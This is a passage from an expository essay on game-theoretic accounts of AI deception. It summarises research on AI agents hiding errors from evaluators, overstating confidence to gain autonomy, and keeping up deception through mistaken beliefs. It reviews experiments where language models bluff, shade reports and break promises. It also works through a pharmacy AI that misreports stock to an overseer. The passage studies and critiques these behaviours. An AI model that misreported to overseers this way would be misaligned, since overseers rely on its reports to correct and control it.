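If the evaluator's suspicion is 50 per cent, hiding errors looks best to her, so it scores highest. Showing errors scores higher only if her suspicion is above 5/6. When Lang and colleagues ran this training with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched at the predicted point.

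### Looking better and being worse

On any run, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate what the agent achieved. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over all of a policy's runs and define two failures relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it causes more overestimation and has a higher apparent value. A policy shows overjustification if it causes less underestimation but has a lower true value.

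Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because, compared with showing them, it raises both the average overestimate (from 0 to 1.5) and the apparent value (from 3.5 to 4.5).

Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But an evaluator with 90 per cent suspicion scores stopping at −4.4, and scores trying and showing any error at −2.5 on average. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see from the log what happened. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

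Their theorem says that training of this kind can go wrong in only these two ways. Take a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and another that looks best but isn't. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The theorem assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation. It also assumes that the evaluator prefers run A to run B with probability

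1/(1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

where a and b are the values she expects the two runs to have, given what she saw, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. Finally, the training procedure has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if she had seen everything.

The proof needs little more than subtraction. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

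The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is truly best, so apparent value minus true value is larger for it. Its overestimate must therefore be larger or its underestimate smaller. A larger overestimate makes it a case of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better, and a smaller underestimate makes it a case of overjustification, because it is also worse.

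The result therefore doesn't predict how often training will go wrong, or by how much. Its definition of "deceptive" is also broad, requiring neither a false statement nor any intention. But the hidden errors do cause a false belief, even by the strict standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani. An agent trained to hide errors never stops after installing the driver, so whenever the log lists only the driver, a failure has been hidden. On seeing such a log, the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure at only one half. If she knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic.

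### Why suspicion is not enough

Evaluators could learn to distrust short logs, which would work in the CUDA example with an even chance of success. Another example by Lang and colleagues shows why it doesn't work in general.

An agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may then try to add a library called NumPy. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. By default, the log records failures but not successes. The agent can turn on a detailed log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, so suppose it reduces the value of a success by 1. If the NumPy installation succeeds half the time, the default method is worth 3 on average, the detailed log 2.5, and skipping NumPy 1.

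Let t be the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python. Skipping NumPy always produces that log, so it looks worth 1 + 5t. The default method produces it only half the time and otherwise shows a failure that brings the total to zero, so on average it looks worth half as much. If t is above 0.3, the agent scores highest by skipping the work and letting the evaluator assume it succeeded. If t is below 0.3, the agent scores highest with the detailed log. The default method is truly best, but it doesn't look best at any fixed value of t.

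A developer could instead build the evaluator's beliefs into the training procedure. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's comparisons didn't contain enough information, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The developer therefore can't tell from her choices how much she values each kind of success. The method also requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes after every possible observation.

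### When confidence earns freedom

Seeing every result doesn't solve the problem if the score rewards something besides accuracy. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that states how likely it is to succeed before it acts. For example, a coding agent might say it is 92 per cent confident that a change to a program will work. An overseer lets the AI proceed if its stated confidence is high enough, and the developer later scores that statement against the result.

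Suppose the AI reports a probability r that it will succeed, and loses (1 − r)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails. Under this squared-error rule, called the Brier score, the AI's average loss is lowest when it reports honestly. If its true chance of success is 0.8, it loses 0.16 on average by reporting 0.8 and 0.17 by reporting 0.9. In general, when the true chance is p, reporting r instead of p raises the average loss by (r − p)².

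Suppose the AI also gets a bonus of 0.04 for any report of at least 0.9, because it may then act without asking permission. At p = 0.8, reporting 0.9 lowers its expected score by 0.01 but earns the 0.04 bonus, so the AI exaggerates. At p = 0.6, exaggerating would lower the score by 0.09, which is more than the bonus, so it tells the truth. The loss equals the bonus when (0.9 − p)² = 0.04, which gives p = 0.7. An AI whose true confidence lies between 0.7 and 0.9 therefore does best to report exactly 0.9.

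In Lovén and colleagues' notation, the bonus is w_A × R, where w_A is the weight on autonomy and R is the value of the task. Accuracy has a weight of w_C, and the AI exaggerates to reach a threshold r_min whenever

w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)²

A gentler approval rule still gives the AI an incentive to overstate its confidence. If the overseer approves a report of r with probability r, the expected bonus is 0.04r, and the AI does best by overstating its confidence by 0.02, or by reporting 1 if its confidence is above 0.98. Any approval rule that depends on the report alters the score, so honesty is no longer always the best policy.

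### Exaggeration the overseer can allow for

An overseer who knows the size of the bonus can correct for it. Suppose she wants to approve only systems whose true chance of success is at least 0.7. If she required a reported chance of 0.7, systems with a true chance as low as 0.5 would report it. She should therefore require 0.9. Systems with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9 will then misreport, but she will approve exactly the systems she wants, as the company did by requiring level 3 on the language test.

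Lovén and colleagues prove that, as long as such a correction is possible, a threshold of this kind gives the overseer the best possible decisions. No rule under which the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report can do as well. The straight-line rule above produces smaller and more uniform exaggerations, but it approves about half the systems whose true chance is 0.5. An overseer who wants the best decisions will therefore choose the threshold, even though it makes many reports false.

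The correction is limited because no one can report more than 1. With a bonus of 0.04, even a threshold of 1 admits systems above 0.8. To exclude everything below 0.9, she must also reduce the bonus to 0.01 or give accuracy four times the weight. She also needs the bonus to be the same for every task, because a single threshold admits less reliable systems on tasks with larger bonuses.

She could also compare reports with results, but small exaggerations are hard to detect. By a standard bound, about 600 tasks are enough to tell a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error either way. Detecting an exaggeration one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many tasks.

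### The trilemma

The theorem that gives the paper its name concerns three things one might want from such a system:

- It always chooses the most valuable action.
- It always reports its true chance of success.
- It always gets approval to act.

If the most valuable action on some tasks has a chance of success below the approval threshold, no policy can always choose that action, report its chance of success accurately and act without asking for permission. An accurate report on those tasks would fall below the threshold. With a strict threshold, the system can achieve any two of the three. It can ask for permission when it is unsure, exaggerate its chance of success, or choose a less valuable action that it is confident about, if one exists.

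This part of the theory has little to do with incentives. Even a perfectly honest system with no goals would face the same limit, because the overseer set the threshold to refuse some actions. The theory predicts misreporting because of the bonus.

The theorem also depends on what "true chance" means. A system is often called calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on nine in ten of the tasks where it reports a 90 per cent chance of success. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance on half its tasks and is certain to succeed on the rest, and it reports 90 per cent for all of them. It passes this test, always gets approval and can always choose the most valuable action, but its reports don't help the overseer tell one task from another. Lovén and colleagues therefore require the report to be right for each task, and they warn that ordinary audits check only this weaker kind of calibration.

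One of their remedies resembles equalising the adviser's commissions. A separate program, the critic, states the confidence, and the developer rewards it only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. However, it must estimate the acting system's chance of success as well as that system does, and errors near the threshold let some unreliable actions through. The other remedy is for the system to commit to handing its doubtful tasks to a competent person or program. Someone must enforce this commitment, because the bonus still gives the system an incentive to exaggerate.

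### Foresight and selection

An AI might report 0.9 because it understands that the overseer approves such reports, or because training favoured exaggeration, even if the AI understands nothing about overseers.

As an example of the second route, suppose five copies of a program face tasks on which the true chance of success is 0.8. Each copy reports its own fixed number, drawn at random from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The developer tries all five on many tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one copy reports 0.9, in which case she keeps a copy that does, even though no copy has represented the bonus, the overseer or its own chance of success.

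Lovén and colleagues likewise describe their model as a summary of the pressures in training, not as an account of what a system thinks when it answers. They prove that a rational agent settles on the exaggerated report, and that an idealised process of evolution does too if it starts with every possible report. They also tested selection directly, by generating several answers from a language model and keeping the best-scoring one. They report that all five of their hypotheses held across 540 configurations, and that two further families of models gave the same results. Such experiments show that selection can produce exaggeration, but not that any model intends it.

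*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* allows for both routes, as its sandbagging model did, because readers can interpret an AI's preferences either literally, as the rewards it pursues, or merely as shorthand for coherent behaviour.

Foresight and selection are two ways of finding the highest-earning policy. A theorem about the best policy applies equally to both, because its premises concern only what each policy earns. Observing the predicted misreport doesn't show which one produced it, since both would lead to it.

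Gradual training and an understanding of the scoring rule can lead to different reports when the training search is imperfect. Suppose a system with a true chance of 0.75 reports it honestly, and training tries only slight variations. A report of 0.76 loses a little accuracy and earns no bonus, so training pulls the report back to 0.75. Gradual training may never reach 0.9, even though it would score higher, whereas a system that understood the rule could report 0.9 immediately. If the chance of approval instead rises smoothly with the report, small steps are enough, and Lovén and colleagues show that gradual methods also end in exaggeration.

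A tester could also change the rule by announcing that the threshold is now 0.8. A system that understands the situation should then report 0.8 where it used to exaggerate to 0.9, while a system with a fixed habit will keep reporting 0.9 until somebody retrains it. But training that included many announced thresholds could have favoured a habit of rounding up to whatever threshold appears in the instructions, which would also produce 0.8. The test is therefore more informative when the new rule is unlike anything in training.

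A credible promise not to punish low confidence can change the behaviour of a system that understands the promise, but a system that misreports out of trained habit will change only when the developer applies the new rule in training.

### When the AI misjudges what earns approval

In these examples, misreporting earns the highest score. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mistaken model of the world could lead an AI to keep misreporting even when honesty earns more.

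Suppose a user says something false, and an AI can either agree or correct him. Users approve of 60 per cent of agreeable answers and 80 per cent of honest ones, so an AI seeking approval would be honest if it knew both figures. But Xu and colleagues assume the AI can only believe that the two approval rates add up to 100 per cent, so that if one is θ, the other is 1 − θ.

If this AI always agrees, it gets 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would earn 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it gets 80 per cent, infers that agreement would earn 20 per cent, and stays honest. An AI that sometimes agrees and sometimes answers honestly settles on agreement if it starts by agreeing more than 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise settles on honesty.

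Raising the approval rate for honest answers to 95 per cent doesn't help an AI that never gives one, but lowering the rate for agreeable answers below one half does, because the AI then concludes that the rate for honest answers must be above one half. For honesty to be the only stable outcome, users must approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeable ones less than half the time. If both rates are below one half, the AI keeps switching between the two kinds of answer because each gets less approval than it expected.

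A second version concerns the risk of getting caught. Suppose successful deception is worth 10 to an AI, honesty 5, and detected deception −10. Deception is then the better policy only if the risk of detection is below 25 per cent. If the true risk is 40 per cent, deception is worth 2 on average, less than honesty. But suppose the AI can only consider risks of up to 20 per cent. However often people catch it, its estimate settles at 20 per cent, the closest figure it can consider, so it expects deception to be worth 6 and keeps deceiving.

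This mechanism differs from the one in Lang and colleagues' examples, where the evaluator had the mistaken beliefs. It also depends heavily on which beliefs the AI is assumed to be unable to hold. If the AI could consider risks from 10 to 60 per cent, it would learn the true figure through repeated deception and switch to honesty. Xu and colleagues call such failures "structural necessities", but the failures are necessary only given these limits. They also report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. That would not by itself show that the models have beliefs restricted in this way, since other causes could produce the same choices.

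The first trap also requires an AI that chooses its answers by predicting which will earn approval. Its mistaken prediction about honesty stops it from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Training that simply reinforced whichever answers earned more approval would favour honesty, because honest answers are approved 80 per cent of the time and misreports 60 per cent, as long as the system sometimes gave both kinds of answer.

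## Do people and language models misreport when the theory says they should?

The theory uses payoffs to predict when players will misreport, but real players may care about other things or fail to find their best policy. Economists have tested the theory by having people play communication games for money. More recently, researchers have put language models in the sender's role, playing for points described in a prompt.

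### People reveal and believe more than the theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a simplified Crawford-Sobel game, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who reported a number to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned 110 points for matching the true number, 84 for missing it by two and 40 for missing it by four. The sender's points depended in the same way on how close the action was to the true number plus d, so d was the sender's bias. The students exchanged their points for dollars and earned about $10 to $32 on average, depending on the session. No two students played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

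In this game, full honesty is an equilibrium when d is 0.5. When d is 1.2 or 2, the most the sender can credibly reveal is which of two groups the number is in, and when d is 4 she can convey nothing. The table compares the observed correlations between true number and message, and between message and action, with those in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias d | True number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual |
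|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative when the conflict grew. But whenever the theory ruled out full honesty, senders revealed more than it predicted, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicted. At d = 1.2, the extra reliance was small enough to be due to chance. Students who played 31 rounds at the same bias showed no clear sign of moving towards equilibrium.

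Senders who reveal a lot aren't necessarily honest. When d was 4 and the true number was 1, the sender wanted the receiver to choose 5. Of the messages that said "5", 44 per cent were sent when the true number was 1 and only 29 per cent when it was 5. Many senders were evidently naming the action they wanted, which is a lie but is informative to anyone who understands it. By the payoff formula, a receiver who chose 3 on hearing "5" would have averaged about 80 points, compared with 70 for one who took the message literally.

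Receivers as a group used the messages less well. At d = 4 they averaged 66 points, although they could have expected 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 37 points, compared with 29 in equilibrium. Some receivers therefore formed false beliefs that benefited senders. This counts as deception even by the strict standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani.

Cai and Wang explain the results with the level-k types that Crawford used for the Normandy landings. Some senders told the truth, and others named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed what they heard, and others subtracted d. About three quarters of the students fitted one of the types, and a mixture of the types with some random error reproduced the results fairly well. A model in which players have correct beliefs about each other but don't always choose their best option also reproduced them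 fairly well, and neither explanation requires that anyone dislike lying.

### When people give up money to stay honest

A dislike of lying is easier to detect in a game where lying clearly pays. Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) used such a game. The sender knew how much each of two options would pay both players, but the receiver knew none of the amounts. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and nearly four in five receivers followed the advice. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of cheap-talk experiments, credit Gneezy with starting this line of research.

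Gneezy varied how much a successful lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver. In a separate test, other participants chose between the same two outcomes without having to lie.

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the extra money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Misreporting did rise with the incentive. When the receiver stood to lose $10, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying. But a sender who cared only about money and expected to be believed would have lied every time. Concern for the receiver partly explains why many didn't, since fewer people lied when he had more to lose. Something else must also have held them back, because in every row fewer people would lie for the money than would take it openly.

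*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, each person rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell whether any particular person lied, but can compare the average report with what fair dice would give. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 per point, people would average $3.50 if they all reported honestly and $6 if they all reported a six, so the participants' average would be about $4.10.

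Larger stakes made little difference in these experiments, so the incentive had less effect than in Gneezy's game. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. The desire to be honest works like Kartik's lying cost. Blume, Lai and Lim leave such experiments out of their survey because only the experimenter receives the report. The experiments show how reluctant people are to say something false for money, but not whether they would exploit a listener who trusted them.

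### Language models that can bluff

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave 18 language models a chance to bluff without suggesting it. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. The language model chose first, in secret, and then wrote a message to its opponent in its own words. The opponent chose last. The prompt listed the points for each outcome.

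A person and another language model independently judged which option the sender claimed to have chosen in each message, and a second person helped settle disagreements. A trial counted as a misreport only if the claim contradicted the actual choice. Each model played 144 trials of this game and 144 of each variation below.

| Change to the game | Models that misreported significantly less, out of 18 |
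|---|---|
| Every outcome is worth zero points | 11 |
| The opponent chooses before the message arrives | 11 |
| Both players do best by choosing the same option (Stag Hunt) | 4 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 |

The first three changes remove or weaken the reason to lie, so in most of the models misreporting rose with the incentive in at least some comparisons. But the evidence on payoffs is weaker than the counts suggest, because sensitivity to the payoffs held up in only four models after Taylor and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons.

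Stag Hunt turned out to be a poor example of a game without a reason to lie. Both players do best if both choose A, but B is safe. A player who fears that the other will choose B has some reason to encourage cooperation by saying A and then choose B. Across all the models, a model said A and then chose B in 244 trials, and said B and then chose A in 66.

It is also hard to say how much misreporting the theory predicts in Matching Pennies. A sender who expects the opponent to believe every message should always lie. But messages have no effect between fully rational opponents, as in the Normandy game, and a sender who picked them at random would misreport half the time. Taylor and Bergen observed a highest rate of about 50 per cent. They note that this is consistent with a rational sender facing a rational opponent, but say that much stronger evidence would be needed to show that this is the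 explanation.

The comparison with the zero-point game is more informative, because models sending random messages would misreport equally often in both games. Many models misreported less when they had nothing to gain, as people with a slight aversion to lying would.

Models with better scores on two reasoning tests tended to respond more to the incentives. For example, a model's score on a test of causal reasoning had a correlation of 0.57 with how much more it misreported in Matching Pennies than in the zero-point game. Versions of Qwen 3 and Mistral Small with extra training in reasoning also misreported more than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that better reasoning caused the extra misreporting. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models did not consistently misreport more.

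### Advisers that add their own bias

The Crawford-Sobel model makes a more exact prediction, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested with eight language models. The prompt gave each language model the true state θ and its bias b, and asked for one short message. A neutral version gave both players' payoff formulas. Another told the language model to maximise its own payoff and described in words what each player wanted. A third said that accurate and honest communication was important, and gave only the language model's own payoff formula. The receiver was a statistical program that later estimated θ from the messages.

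Almost every model reported θ + b. When θ was 0.40 and b was 0.12, for example, they typically reported 0.52. At the smallest positive bias, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum, and at zero bias the models reported θ exactly. The misreport therefore grew almost one for one with the bias. Emphasising honesty instead of payoff made almost no difference.

The amount of information in the messages fell much less than it does in equilibrium. The table shows how much the messages revealed about θ, on a scale where 100 per cent means the receiver can always tell which twentieth of its range θ lies in. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its messages.

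| Bias b | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% |

Like Cai and Wang's students, the models revealed more than the theory allows. They also told the same simple lie as many of the students, naming the action they wanted. The models gave false numbers so readily that a lying cost isn't needed to explain why they revealed too much. The numbers may not even have been lies in Sobel's sense, because "0.52" could be either a report of the state or a recommended action, and as a recommendation it would state the sender's preference accurately.

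The exaggeration gained the senders nothing, because the receiver learned to subtract the bias. Naming only the correct interval, as in the equilibrium, is a best policy against a receiver who expects intervals, but it would have been worse for the senders against this one, who had learned to decode exact numbers. At b = 0.12, a sender who reveals everything to this receiver loses 0.0144 on average, while one who names only the correct interval loses 0.0496.

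Hasani Balyani and colleagues also checked whether the models could play the equilibrium. They told each model how many intervals the equilibrium had, but not their boundaries. The four reasoning models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. The other four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never did.

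The experiment can't show whether the reasoning models derived the formula or remembered it, since it is standard in economics. The researchers did test whether the models would accept any number of intervals, by giving them a number two higher than any equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a correct interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", which fitted the impossible number.

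The study also shows that a scoring method can easily hide strategic behaviour. The original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and put it on the same scale as reports such as "0.51". It therefore counted only two intervals in GPT-5.5's reports, although the model had stated the boundaries of all seven to six decimal places. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages.

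The experiment covers only fairly small conflicts of interest. Its largest bias is 12 per cent of the range of possible states, whereas Cai and Wang's largest was 50 per cent. The theory predicts that communication will stop altogether at 25 per cent, and these results don't show what language models would do beyond that point.

### Breaking promises that someone else made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do what they have publicly announced. The study put nine models through six games, mostly with three to five players. In one game, diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. In a group of five, a diner who promised to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more. The other four together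 pay an extra 4.8, so the group is worse off by 1.

The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues also sorted the broken promises by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The rate was 28 per cent when breaking a promise would help the group but not the model, and 19 per cent when it would benefit neither.

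Models therefore broke promises more often when they stood to gain, as the theory predicts. But these figures compare kinds of opportunity and don't show whether models broke promises more often when the gain was larger. The games also differ between kinds of opportunity, because in some games, including the one with the diners, any broken promise that benefits the player also harms the group.

The experimenters also assigned every announcement and told the model, in effect, "You publicly announced this." They did this to give all models the same opportunities, but it means no model made a promise in order to mislead anyone. The models had no real audience either, since the other players' announcements were also part of the prompt.

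A model could break its promises at a high rate simply by ignoring the announcement it was assigned. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. If each possible announcement is equally common, a player that ignores its own will break its promise in half of the scenarios in the two-action games and five sixths of those in the six-action games. The average is 66.7 per cent if the games count equally. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five. The match suggests that this model ignored its announcements, though other behaviour could produce the same figure. In theory, a player who cares only about the payoff in a single game should ignore its announcement, because it does not change which action has the highest payoff.

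This would also help to explain a finding by Shi and colleagues, who had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that models gave alongside 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness that the model had broken its promise. The researchers describe this as unreflective pursuit of payoffs. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its promise without mentioning it.

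### Do models trust each other's messages?

Misreporting to language models would be pointless if they ignored messages from other players. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four repeated games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. Models switched actions between rounds 64 per cent of the time without messages and 19 per cent with them. Messages also led both players to choose the cooperative option more often in each game, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

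An earlier study with the same models, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), found that messages made play in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma steadier in most cases, even though the prompt said the messages were not binding and advised caution about them. Some of the effect had nothing to do with what the other player said, so trust may not fully explain it. One of the four models, Falcon 3, steadied by about the same amount when it received unrelated text instead of its partner's message.

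Both studies measure how steadily the models play and don't check whether the messages are true. If models cooperate more after exchanging messages, their promises may have been honest, but the increase doesn't show how often a model promised one thing and did another.

### Points in a prompt and newer models

A student who lied successfully in Cai and Wang's game took home more money, but in all the language-model experiments above, the payoffs were only numbers in the prompt, and no one used them to train the models. The results show how models respond to a description of incentives, which may differ from how they would behave if the outcome affected something they had been trained to pursue.

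A model that misreports may also be obeying its prompt. Shi and colleagues told the models that their goal was to maximise their final payout, so a model that broke a promise for gain was following instructions. Taylor and Bergen's results are more informative on this point, because their prompts did not mention deception and a model could still change its message when lying became useless.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in which reinforcement-learning agents played the Crawford-Sobel game and tended to communicate less information as the sender's bias grew. These simulations test the theory's incentives more directly than a prompt can, because the payoffs shaped the agents' policies. But the agents learned only this game, so they may not behave like a language model trained on many other tasks.

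The age of the tested models also limits how far the results apply to systems in use in October 2026. Taylor and Bergen tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models, one of which was no longer available by the time they ran the reasoning tests. Shi and colleagues used more recent models, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models in any of these experiments are the four reasoning models in the adviser study, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to theirs.

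The existing results for newer models are mixed. In Matching Pennies, better reasoners adjusted their misreports more to the incentives. In the adviser game, the newer reasoning models could often describe the equilibrium when given a hint, but without one they added their bias to the true number, as the older models did.

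## Do the models show that deception follows from ordinary means-end reasoning?

Means-end reasoning is choosing actions to achieve a goal. Experiments can show that language models misreport when a prompt gives them a reason to, but not that misreporting follows from having a goal alone. The second claim is about logic, and we can check it by writing out the premises.

Suppose an AI system looks after a hospital pharmacy's stock of a drug, and its goal is to avoid days of shortage. Every month it reports how many boxes are left, and the manager orders an extra delivery if the number is below 100. This month there are 120. An extra delivery would prevent four days of shortage on average. One month in ten, the manager counts the boxes herself before deciding. If she caught the system in a false report, she would take it off the job, which would cause ten extra days of shortage.

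If the system reports 120, no delivery comes. If it reports 90, it can expect to prevent 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 days of shortage, so it does better to report 90.

### The argument and its gaps

This conclusion rests on six premises:

1. The system chooses its reports by their consequences for a goal.
2. The overseer's action affects that goal.
3. Her action depends on what the system reports.
4. The truth would bring an action that is worse for the goal.
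5. A false report is available, and she is likely enough to act on it.
6. The false report costs less than it gains.

Let G be the difference that the better action makes to the goal. Let p be the probability that the false report brings about that action, t the probability that the truth does, and c the expected cost of the false report. The false report beats the truth when

(p − t) × G > c

In the pharmacy, this is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with a cost of 1. The premises don't include a wish to deceive. The system accounts for the manager's response just as it would account for delivery time, and it would report the truth if doing so brought the delivery.

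However, the premises show only that the false report works better than simply reporting the true number. The system might do better still by explaining why 100 boxes is too low a threshold, or by lending 30 boxes to another ward and truthfully reporting 90. For misreporting to be the best policy, every honest alternative must do worse. Many of the models meet this condition by allowing few alternatives. In the Shutdown Game, for instance, the AI can only help or refuse.

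The argument also doesn't show that anyone ends up with a false belief. If the manager knew that the system reported 90 every month, she would ignore the report. Then p would equal t, and the false report would gain nothing. We can use game theory to work out what she will do when she takes the system's policy into account.

| Premise | How the models treat it |
|---|---|
| The system has a goal | They assume it |
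| The overseer's action affects the goal | They assume it when they set the payoffs |
| Her action depends on the report | They derive it from her best response, but it is false in a babbling equilibrium |
| The truth brings a worse action | They derive it from a conflict of interest, which most of them assume |
| A false report is available and she will act on it | They assume which reports are possible, and derive how she responds |
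| The cost is below the gain | They assume the cost and derive the gain |

The work on scoring by Lang and colleagues and by Lovén and colleagues is a partial exception, since it shows how a developer's own scoring rule can create the conflict.

*AI Deception* goes further, concluding that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when external conditions trigger it. But if the pharmacy manager counted the boxes in more than two of every seven months, a system with the same abilities and goal would do better to tell the truth. One could reply that the system would then lack a sufficient incentive. On that reading, the claim holds, but it means only that a system misreports when misreporting serves it best.

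Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make a similar claim about systems in which one AI agent delegates tasks to others. They argue that scheming is "a rational response to imperfect monitoring" for a sub-agent that has a conflicting goal, private information and an awareness of oversight. They say sub-agents have private information because each sees material that the supervisor doesn't, and a supervisor that checked everything would lose the benefit of delegating.

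Their own example shows that these conditions are not sufficient. A mine owner can't see how hard her worker tries. If he works hard, the mine yields $2,000 with probability 2/3 and otherwise $500. If he shirks, the probability falls to 1/3. Without a bonus he shirks, and she expects $1,000. If she promises him $100 for the larger yield, he works hard and her expected profit rises to about $1,433. (This bonus is just enough if he needs $33 to make up for the effort.) He still dislikes effort, she still can't watch him, and he knows it, but he no longer gains by shirking. Rauba and colleagues would accept this, since they say that scheming arises without a suitable mechanism and propose that researchers design such mechanisms.

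### Does the system have a goal at all?

One objection to the first premise is that even people don't reliably maximise anything, so there is little reason to expect language models to do so. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers explicitly train these systems to optimise an objective, which makes the assumption more natural for them than for people. This reply is incomplete, because a system trained to optimise a score may end up pursuing that score, pursuing something else, or merely having a collection of habits that happened to score well.

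*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* tries to avoid the difficulty by treating preferences as shorthand for coherent behaviour. It cites work from 2023 in which GPT's choices often passed economists' tests of consistency, and work from 2025 in which larger models made more consistent pairwise choices. The paper predicts that competition will make systems more coherent because inconsistency is costly. For example, an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each trade around the circle and end up with the same option it started with and less money.

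If preferences are just a summary of behaviour, however, they can't explain it. Observing that a system misreports and concluding that it prefers the results of misreporting explains nothing. The theory is informative when preferences inferred from one set of choices predict what the system will report in a different setting. That test is hard to pass because, as the paper acknowledges, measured preferences can change with the prompt. Even if the prediction succeeded, it would show only that the system behaved as it would if it used means-end reasoning, and selection in training could also produce that behaviour.

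The prospect of more capable AI is a better reason to study idealised agents than the claim that current systems resemble them. A safety method that works only because a system reasons badly may fail on a successor that reasons better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the mechanism-design paper, says in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* that it hopes treating AI agents as strategic will lead to safety methods that still work as the agents become more capable.

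The agenda also identifies where standard results may break down. Carroll (2015) shows that when a principal doesn't know what an agent can do, she does best to pay it a fixed share of what it produces. As UK AISI points out, this assumes that the agent can't do her severe harm, for example through sabotage.

The argument predicts nothing about a system that has no goal, but such a system may still misreport. For example, a model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce the many lies in its training data.

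### Deception without a long-term plan

Steven Byrnes describes three routes to deception in *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*. Two are imitation and training on human approval, which rewards telling people what they want to hear. The third is means-end reasoning, which he illustrates by imagining an AI that is rewarded whenever its bank balance rises. If training worked well enough, the AI might learn to send emails that trick strangers into wiring it money.

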